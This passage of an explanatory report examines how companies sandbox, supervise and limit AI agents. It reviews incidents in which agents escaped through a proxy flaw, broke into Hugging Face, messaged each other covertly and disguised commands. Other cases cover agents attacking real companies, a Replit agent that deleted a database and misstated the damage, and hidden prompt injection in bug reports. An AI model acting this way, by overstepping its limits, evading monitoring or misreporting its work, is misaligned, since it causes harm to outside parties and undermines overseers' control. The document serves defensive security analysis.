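
Agyn lets a company choose its sandbox in the settings, so Marlow would have to decide whether an ordinary container was enough. Benkovich and Valkov, who built Agyn, say they still need to add finer rules for connections to individual services, a firm spending limit, and wider coverage for their access rules. They compared five platforms on seven features they chose themselves, and only Agyn had all seven. They report no attack tests and no measurements of cost or delay.

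### Cost and delay

Most published measurements suggest that isolation adds little to an agent's total response time, mainly because language models are slow. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence took roughly 20% to 40% longer, which could matter for an agent that searches large folders.

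Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without Airlock's second virtual machine. The second machine raised the average task time by 7%, from 85.7 seconds to 91.4. Work on the local machine slowed by 33%, but calls to the model took most of the time. The outside ledger added another 4%, for an average of 95.0 seconds. If Marlow's 120 daily tickets were similar, the two measures together would add about 19 minutes of waiting a day, or roughly nine seconds per ticket. The tests used a development board that imitated the necessary Arm processor features, because no commercial chip had them yet, so the delays may differ on commercial hardware.

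The overhead matters more for very short jobs. *Sandlock* gives the example of a program that runs for 50 milliseconds, where setting up a container or microVM can take disproportionate effort. The paper's own sandbox is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions already built into Linux.

Separating the parts can even save time. When Anthropic moved the program that runs the model out of the container, sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need, and the typical wait for the first output fell by about 60%.

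Inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle to sandboxing than slowness. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what users could do in five microVM sandboxes for programming agents. Two of them, including the paper's own design, passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each. The scores aren't a fair ranking because some of the sandboxes were meant for other uses, but developers are likely to turn off a sandbox if they can't do their work in it.

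### Counting the machines an agent can reach

Segmentation can look more effective than it is if a company counts only direct connections. The total also includes whatever the agent can affect through the services it contacts:

total reach = machines the agent can contact ∪ machines it can affect through each service

The symbol ∪ means combining the lists and counting each machine once.

On a flat network, Marlow's patching agent could try to connect to all 5,000 machines. After segmentation, it can reach only six: its own server and the five services in the next table.

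But the agent can still send commands to the update server. The table shows how many machines the agent could affect through each service by making permitted requests, and how many it could affect by breaking into the service. The "limited" columns show the numbers after Marlow restricts the services themselves.

| Service | Permitted requests | Permitted requests, limited | Break-in | Break-in, limited |
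| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update server | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Identity provider | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Package proxy | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Gateway to the device-records database | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Segmentation alone therefore leaves the agent's total reach at 5,000 machines. The most useful change is to make the update server accept only approved patches from the agent, and only for the servers named in the current job. For a job covering 40 servers, this cuts the agent's reach through permitted requests from 5,000 to 40.

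Two more changes reduce the damage from a break-in. Marlow can use separate update servers for its 600 servers and its 4,400 laptops and desktops, and let the agent contact only those that update the 600 servers. It can also make every server check the software maker's signature on each package, and keep signing keys off the package proxy. An intruder who broke into the proxy could then withhold packages but couldn't alter them unnoticed.

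The identity provider is harder to limit because every account depends on it. Marlow can make a break-in less likely by letting the agent only request tokens there, but a successful break-in would still put all 5,000 machines at risk.

If a bad patch gave an attacker control of the 40 servers, the attacker could also try every service those servers are allowed to contact, so Marlow would have to repeat the count from each server.

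### The work of mapping a network

To segment a network, a company first has to find out which connections it needs. Marlow's 5,000 machines form about 12.5 million pairs. Most pairs never communicate, but blocking the wrong connection could stop payroll or leave lorries in the depot. The rules also need updating whenever somebody adds a program or moves a database.

CISA recommends that a company work through one group of systems at a time, identifying everything the group depends on, writing the rules and testing them before enforcing them. During the test, the network can record connections that break the rules instead of blocking them, which reveals dependencies the company missed. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) also includes mapping the flow of data as one of its main measures.

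Testing can't find every dependency. If Marlow records connections for a month, it will miss a job that runs only at the end of the financial year. Marlow could ask each department about rare jobs and have a technician ready to restore a blocked connection quickly.

Workload identities make the rules easier to manage. If Marlow sorted its 600 servers into 30 roles, it would have to consider 465 pairs of roles, including each role paired with itself, instead of 179,700 pairs of servers. Marlow would still have to assign each server the correct role.

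Marlow also doesn't have to map the whole network before confining an agent. The patching agent is new and needs only five internal services, so the company can block all other traffic from the agent's server now and deal with its older systems later.

### Less visibility and new software to trust

Isolation can hide an agent from a company's own security software. Businesses that tried Claude Cowork asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside it. It couldn't because the virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Marlow could monitor the traffic leaving the virtual machine, though it would see less of what the agent was doing inside.

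Every layer also adds software that may have flaws. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the hypervisors held up well, but the Cowork files got out through a proxy that Anthropic had built itself. Marlow would probably do better with widely used sandboxes and as little custom code around them as possible, although it would then depend on the sandbox supplier to keep intruders out of the supplier's updates.

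## The view that agents should do only low-risk work under supervision

An agent with narrow permissions in a well-built sandbox can still misuse the access it has. Cyber agencies in five countries therefore want companies to limit the work they give agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with two American agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

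The agencies' main reason is that a company can't be sure in advance what its agent will do. Tests of agents are immature, small changes in wording can alter the results, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. Until testing and standards improve, the agencies want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest also considering safer alternatives, including dropping the task.

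### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker poses as the agent | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up badly | A support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the old approval |
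| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or follows an attacker's instructions | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others | One agent invents an answer, and the next agent treats it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused the harm | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

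A single incident can involve several of these. In the agencies' main scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents come to accept whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and through it gains all the agent's rights. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

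The organisation had considered the tool low-risk, but the tool was connected to an agent that could spend money. A risk rating therefore has to cover everything a component can affect. Under the agencies' rule, the organisation would not have let an agent approve payments, but the agent could still have compared quotes and drafted contracts for a person to sign.

### Raising autonomy in stages

The agencies accept that a company may later want its agent to do more. They recommend starting with little access and independence, increasing both as the agent proves reliable, and reducing them after failures.

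Marlow's ticket agent might begin by drafting replies for a technician to send. If the drafts are good, it could send routine replies itself while the technician checks a sample. Later, it might order spare parts up to a spending limit.

Marlow can estimate how much evidence each step requires. If an agent handles n tickets in a row without a serious error, there is a standard rule of thumb for the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

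highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

At 120 tickets a day, Marlow would need two and a half working days without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, and 25 working days, or 3,000 tickets, to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 30 errors a year, which might be acceptable in replies about batteries but not in commands to erase laptops.

The formula assumes that future tickets will resemble past ones. An attacker can write a ticket unlike any the agent has seen, so a clean record is much better evidence about honest mistakes than about attacks. The record is also weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently when it detects that someone is checking its work.

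### Separate roles

The agencies also want companies to divide work among agents with separate roles, such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In a natural version, the Orchestrator plans the work, the Reader gathers information and the Actuator makes changes. At Marlow, the Reader would see Dana's ticket but couldn't order anything. The Orchestrator would give the Actuator only a part number and a machine number, so the Actuator could order a battery without ever seeing the ticket.

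An instruction planted in the ticket would then reach an agent that can't carry it out. But the Reader could still pass the instruction along in its summary, so Marlow would need to restrict what the agents can send each other. A fixed form with two numbers is much harder to use for an attack than a paragraph of text.

The agencies suggest that several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also have to approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents may add less protection than it appears to. If three agents each miss a malicious request 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it once in 1,000 attempts. But three copies of the same model probably share many weaknesses, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

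The agencies would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent with that power could remove every other limit on its access. An agent could still get around the ban by passing rights to a second agent, so any delegation without prior approval must have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The company, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

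### Approval by habit

Human approval protects a company only if people read what they approve. NIST compares approving without reading to a known weakness in sign-in systems that send a prompt to the user's phone. An attacker who has the password can trigger prompts repeatedly until the user gets tired and accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can also lead its user to approve requests without reading them, even with no attacker involved. The log will then show that the user authorised an action they never considered.

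Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

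The testers might have been more careful with their own company's systems than they were in a test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, NIST's account of fatigue would predict the decline within sessions, which is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

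### Asking less often

One remedy is a sandbox like Claude Code's, in which the agent has to ask permission only to go outside its limits.

Another option is to have people approve a whole plan. NIST says model providers are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve an agent's intended actions in advance. People seem to give plans more thought, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have wanted a different approach, so the gap is better evidence that people pay attention to plans than that they can spot danger in them. Plan approval works only if software makes the agent follow the plan, as CaMeL does for predictable tasks.

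A third option is to require approval only for actions that the company can't undo. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, lists deletions, payments, access changes and external communications in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. At Marlow, the rule might look like this:

| Action | Can Marlow undo it? | Who approves it |
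| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to an employee | Yes, by sending a correction | Nobody |
| Order a cheap spare part | Usually, by returning it | Nobody, below a spending limit |
| Email an outside supplier | No | A technician |
| Erase a laptop | Only if Marlow has a copy of the files | Two administrators |

If the ticket agent takes five steps on each of 120 tickets, a technician who has to approve every step would get 600 requests in an eight-hour day and reach the 50th after about 40 minutes. If only actions that Marlow can't undo need approval, and one ticket in 20 involves one such action, the technician gets six requests a day and has time to read them.

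However, reversibility can be hard to judge. Marlow can restore a changed setting, but if the change stops lorries leaving for three hours, restoring it doesn't undo the delay. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but if the agent later sends the contents to a stranger, nobody can reverse the leak.

### A deleted database

A company can make more actions reversible by keeping good backups. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

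The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked because the deletion had not destroyed the earlier versions that the platform kept.

Lemkin's instruction didn't protect the database because nothing enforced it. The backup worked even though the agent had ignored him and was wrong about the damage. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. That would stop an agent from deleting a live database when it is only supposed to be writing code.

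A backup gives this protection only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete or overwrite the copies, and somebody has tested that the copies can be restored. The company can still lose whatever has changed since the last copy. If Marlow copied its ticket database every hour, it would lose about 15 tickets to a deletion just before the next copy. With one copy a night, it could lose all 120. Backups don't help with stolen data or with a payment that has already gone out.

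### Supervision by software

People can't watch thousands of agents at once, so some companies are handing part of the supervision to software. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 19 October 2026) describes Microsoft's approach. Microsoft treats an agent like an employee with access to important systems, who could make a mistake or come under an attacker's control.

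In The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, gives a further reason, which is that models trained to get results can end up exploiting loopholes and don't reliably follow an organisation's norms. She warns that agents may even collude with one another without an attacker's involvement.

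Microsoft's answer is a set of "guardian agents" that supervise other agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. Microsoft's security products look for agents on the company's machines and accounts. The company can enter each one in a register with an owner and an identity of its own.
2. The system continuously estimates each agent's risk. It considers what the agent can reach, how much harm it could do, and whether its actions are drifting away from what the user or the company intended.
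3. As the risk rises, the system restricts the agent according to the company's policy. It can block changes while still allowing the agent to read, narrow the data it can reach, cut network connections, withdraw temporary access or require a person's approval.
4. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate the agent or stop it.

Suppose an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and then tries to do something unrelated. The system could take away its right to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. The employee who uses the agent would keep their own access.

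This graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. If a guardian wrongly flagged 1% of the ticket agent's 600 daily steps, it would raise six false alarms a day. Stopping the agent each time would interrupt the help desk. If the guardian only suspended orders and outside email until a technician had checked the alarm, the agent could keep answering questions.

The main objection is that a guardian agent also relies on a model, which can make mistakes or be manipulated by planted text. Microsoft partly addresses this by surrounding the models with conventional controls that follow fixed rules. Even if a guardian misses an attack, a fixed rule can still stop the expenses agent from gaining any right its user lacks.

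Anthropic has measured a simpler automatic supervisor, Claude Code's auto mode. It sends each action that Claude Code proposes to a classifier, which blocks those it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for permission.

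The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%) and let 110 through. Under these conditions, having a person review every command adds almost no protection beyond the classifier.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic improved it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says these attacks were harsher than normal use, so the miss rate on ordinary work may be quite different.

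Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

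### Logs and revocation

A supervisor, human or automatic, needs a reliable record of what the agent did. Cragg advises companies never to use an agent's own report as that record, and Lemkin's experience shows why. The company should instead compare the report with the system logs.

Agents have weakened monitoring that they could change. The agencies would therefore give agents no write access to logs and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. These controls would prevent another of their scenarios, in which an update agent deletes firewall logs because someone outside the IT team asks it to. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that one can reveal a gap in another.

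Keeping logs is easier than noticing problems in them. The agencies acknowledge that agents produce large, repetitive records. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI didn't catch its agents' recent break-ins even though it had all the logs. He thinks monitoring should be judged by whether it would catch such an incident. Marlow could test its own monitoring by having a technician imitate a hijacked agent and timing the security team's response.

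Response time matters because agents work quickly. Suppose Marlow's patching agent patches one server a minute and starts installing the wrong patch. If a technician notices and withdraws its access after 15 minutes, 15 servers will have the wrong patch. An automatic restriction after two minutes would limit the damage to two servers.

Revocation also has to cover work the agent has already handed to other systems. If the agent gave the update server a list of 40 servers at the start, withdrawing the agent's access wouldn't stop the update server from working through the list. Marlow would need to revoke the agent's tokens, cancel its queued jobs, and disable any other agents it had started. Marlow would then have to repair the servers that already had the wrong patch, since revocation doesn't undo changes already made.

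### Low-risk work in practice

Many companies already use agents more freely than a strict reading of the agencies' rule would allow. Terrell Cox, a deputy head of security at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the company operates in a world of hundreds of thousands of agents. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight.

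These companies still supervise their agents, but mostly by checking finished work. Adobe's engineers receive completed changes to review, and Nuro's staff review the results in the morning. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when needed. He reviews the work more closely when it affects other teams.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which suggests that they expect agents to take some. Their conclusion describes low-risk tasks as the place to begin. The rule therefore makes most sense as a starting point that a company may move beyond once it has evidence and working controls.

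The rule is easier to apply to single actions than to whole jobs, because a job's name can be a poor guide to its risk. An agent that writes software for a bank can do little damage to the live system if it edits a separate copy of the code, at least until somebody releases the change. An agent that answers help-desk tickets becomes dangerous if it can also reset passwords.

The ban on sensitive tasks is harder to reconcile with current practice. Programming agents read private source code, and office agents read email and contracts. An engineer who reviews an agent's overnight work can reject a bad change, but the change won't show whether the agent also sent a confidential file elsewhere. Companies that rely on checking finished work therefore need strict limits on what their agents can read and where they can send it.

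Keeping agents away from risky work can also create risks. When attackers are about to exploit a flaw, a company that relies on people to find and patch every affected server may finish too late. But supervision need not take long. An agent could identify the 40 servers that need an urgent patch and propose a schedule, and an engineer could check the whole plan in a few minutes.

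## Whether limits on access hold in practice

The advice to keep agents on low-risk work rests partly on doubts about whether access limits hold. If a capable agent can escape a sandbox, or a hijacked one can turn a little access into a lot, Marlow can't judge the possible damage from a list of permissions. The incidents of 2026 and recent penetration tests provide some evidence, which people have read in two ways.

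Agents may gain access they should not have because they are capable enough to get past the limits, or because the limits were missing, too wide or misconfigured. If capability is the cause, investigators should find that the limits were in place and correctly set up, and escapes should become more common as models improve. If the limits were at fault, investigators should find open connections, shared passwords and accounts with far more access than they needed, and agents should have stopped wherever a company had set a narrow limit and checked it.

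Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes the second view, arguing that OpenAI's incident in July 2026 was mainly a failure of containment and that the security basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome. OpenAI also defends those basics, but in its technical report on the incident it leans towards the first view. It advises companies to assume that models may find and exploit previously unknown flaws, and never to treat any single control as fully reliable.

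### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its products, such as filters that block dangerous cyber work and a second model that reviews risky actions. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of what followed. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

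Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection. It could install software through Artifactory, a package proxy inside OpenAI's network. Agents used previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet. As with Marlow's patching agent and the update server, each agent could reach much more than the systems it connected to directly.

Once online, agents found credentials that people had accidentally exposed. They used some of these credentials on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold material from the test. They got in through the machines that process uploaded datasets. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one of those machines to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

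In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The company recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to this test or a related one. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

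*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that, within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

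Impossible tasks made this behaviour more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Marlow could create a similar situation by ordering its patching agent to fix a flaw that has no patch.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package proxy, and about 700 joined the attack. An agent that found a working credential could post it for the rest.

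The agents started communicating without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given many of them the same proxy credential, which let them leave files where others could read them. Wijk and colleagues note that the proxy wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents found another way to leave messages, using only the access they needed to install packages.

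OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Their refusal didn't protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents carried on.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was scanning the internal network, but they decided it didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the proxy. Staff investigated, found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilt it with tighter settings. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

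Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. The attackers had spread through its clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it.

The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its research network led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

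OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Both results come from experiments run after the incident, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring, so the results may overstate how well these safeguards would have handled an unfamiliar attack.

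### Limits that held during the attack

Some narrower limits worked. One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent had to use the proxy.

Two AI agents broke into the same kind of server on Hugging Face's network, and much of the difference in the damage they did came from what their stolen credentials allowed. A GPT-5.6 agent took a temporary credential that let it read information about the server and the work running there, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for other secrets. Another agent took a different credential that gave access to a key for the tool that manages the company's clusters, and it used the key to get an administrator's view of a whole cluster.

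The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that the barriers between that customer and the rest of its platform had held.

Access limits held less well on OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine there through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. They then became administrators of the cluster by using service accounts that had too many permissions. Patching the flaw and giving the accounts fewer permissions would have made this much harder, however capable the agents were.

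The evidence on logs is less clear. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each investigation used.

### Anthropic's open connection

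OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. A later search, which started with about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious, apart from a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in August.

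In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test systems connected to the internet. An outside company, Irregular, had built those systems. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's products.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
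| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
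| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

None of these agents had to escape from a sandbox. In the first three incidents Anthropic found, the agents broke into the companies with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The two companies Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

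Anthropic at first described the four incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to failures in the models. In September it partly changed its mind, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the systems had been isolated as intended, without the open connection that let the agents reach real companies.

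Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in tests inside the company's own sandboxes, automatic monitors found no case in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems. The monitors found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandbox. This supports the second reading, though the monitors may have missed escapes. Anthropic's first review of its cyber tests had missed one of the four incidents.

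### The Medicare portal

An agent on a less aggressive task can also break into systems. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an internal test when a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restrictions and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

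The government doesn't believe the agent saw personal information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the non-public material included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened.

The public accounts don't explain how the agent got past the portal's restrictions, so it isn't clear whether those restrictions were sound. OpenAI's limits on the agent are easier to judge. The agent needed to read published statistics, but it could also write files to someone else's server. A rule that allowed it only to read public pages might have prevented some of what happened, although an agent can sometimes reach private files just by requesting them.

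### The hijacked tool at Binance

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own, and argued that the other steps needed no AI.

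Someone who hijacks a company's own agent gains its privileges, so the thieves in the Binance case may not have had to break any limit on the tool. Whether those limits failed or were too loose depends on what the tool could do and whether its work required that much access.

### What penetration testers found

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agent products in 2025.

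The first product was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs in software projects. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions in the report as text that the assistant read but the page didn't display. When a project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, the assistant followed the hidden instructions. Its developers had limited it to a list of permitted commands, but some of those could start other programs, which let the testers run whatever they wanted. They could then connect to their own server and reach stored copies of other projects' code.

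The developers had assumed that an owner who asked for help was consenting to everything the assistant did. They also relied on monitoring designed for ordinary applications, which didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run code on the supplier's machines. The testers found no limits on outbound connections. The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and files left from one session could be visible in another.

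NVIDIA's testers assessed what they call "multiple" agents over six months, ranging from coding tools to assistants that run all the time. They don't give a number. Their results mostly match IBM's:

| Weakness | IBM: bug-fixing assistant | IBM: agent-building platform | NVIDIA's assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without suitable rights could direct the agent | Yes | Not the focus of the test | Recurred |
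| The agent's tools could run arbitrary code | Yes | Yes | Recurred |
| The agent's machine could connect to an attacker's server | Yes | Yes | Recurred |
| Secrets or other sensitive data were within reach | Yes | Yes | Recurred |

Eykholt and colleagues report no controls that stopped them. NVIDIA found that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. Blocks on outbound connections slowed its testers down, but even when the testers couldn't send stolen credentials over the network, they could often get the agent to display the credentials in the chat window. A credential broker would have prevented this.

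These findings can't show how common the weaknesses are. IBM describes only two products, and NVIDIA lists what its testers typically saw in the agents they exploited, without saying how many they tried and failed to exploit.

Adding limits can also create mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and found allowlists for users, tools, sessions and more. The rules for which list takes priority were complicated, so a user could easily write a policy that didn't do what they intended. An audit might not catch the error, because each setting could be valid on its own.

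### Sorting the cases

A limit can be said to have failed if a competent reviewer would have approved it before the incident. If the reviewer would instead have found an open connection or unnecessary access, the limit was missing or too wide.

| Case | State of the limit | Reading it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet, May | The package proxy had a flaw that the agents discovered | Limit failed |
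| They reach it again, July | Another unknown flaw, after weeks of warnings about the same proxy | Limit failed, but OpenAI had reason to distrust it |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in dataset processing, and exposed customer credentials | Mostly limit failed |
| Agents spread inside Hugging Face | Some credentials gave access to many other systems | Mostly too wide |
| Agents take over OpenAI's research cluster | Unpatched machine and excessive permissions | Too wide |
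| Anthropic's four incidents | Internet connection left open | Missing |
| Medicare portal | Restrictions in place, but of unknown quality | Unclear |
| Binance's AI tool | Extent of its access unknown | Unclear |
| IBM's two tests | Weak command list, poor isolation and open outbound connections | Missing or too wide |
| NVIDIA's assessments | The same gaps in several agents | Mostly missing |

The second reading explains more of the cases, but the count favours it regardless of how strong good limits are. An agent that finds a way out that was left open doesn't need to look for an unknown flaw, so Anthropic's incidents can't show whether its models could have escaped from a sealed sandbox. Companies whose limits held are also missing from the count, because they have no incident to report.

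OpenAI's case is only one, but it shows that agents can find new flaws in widely used software and combine them, at least when they have a great deal of time and no production safeguards. It also shows that the damage after an escape depends heavily on ordinary weaknesses. Without the exposed credentials and overly broad accounts, the agents would have found it harder to get into Hugging Face and to spread once inside.

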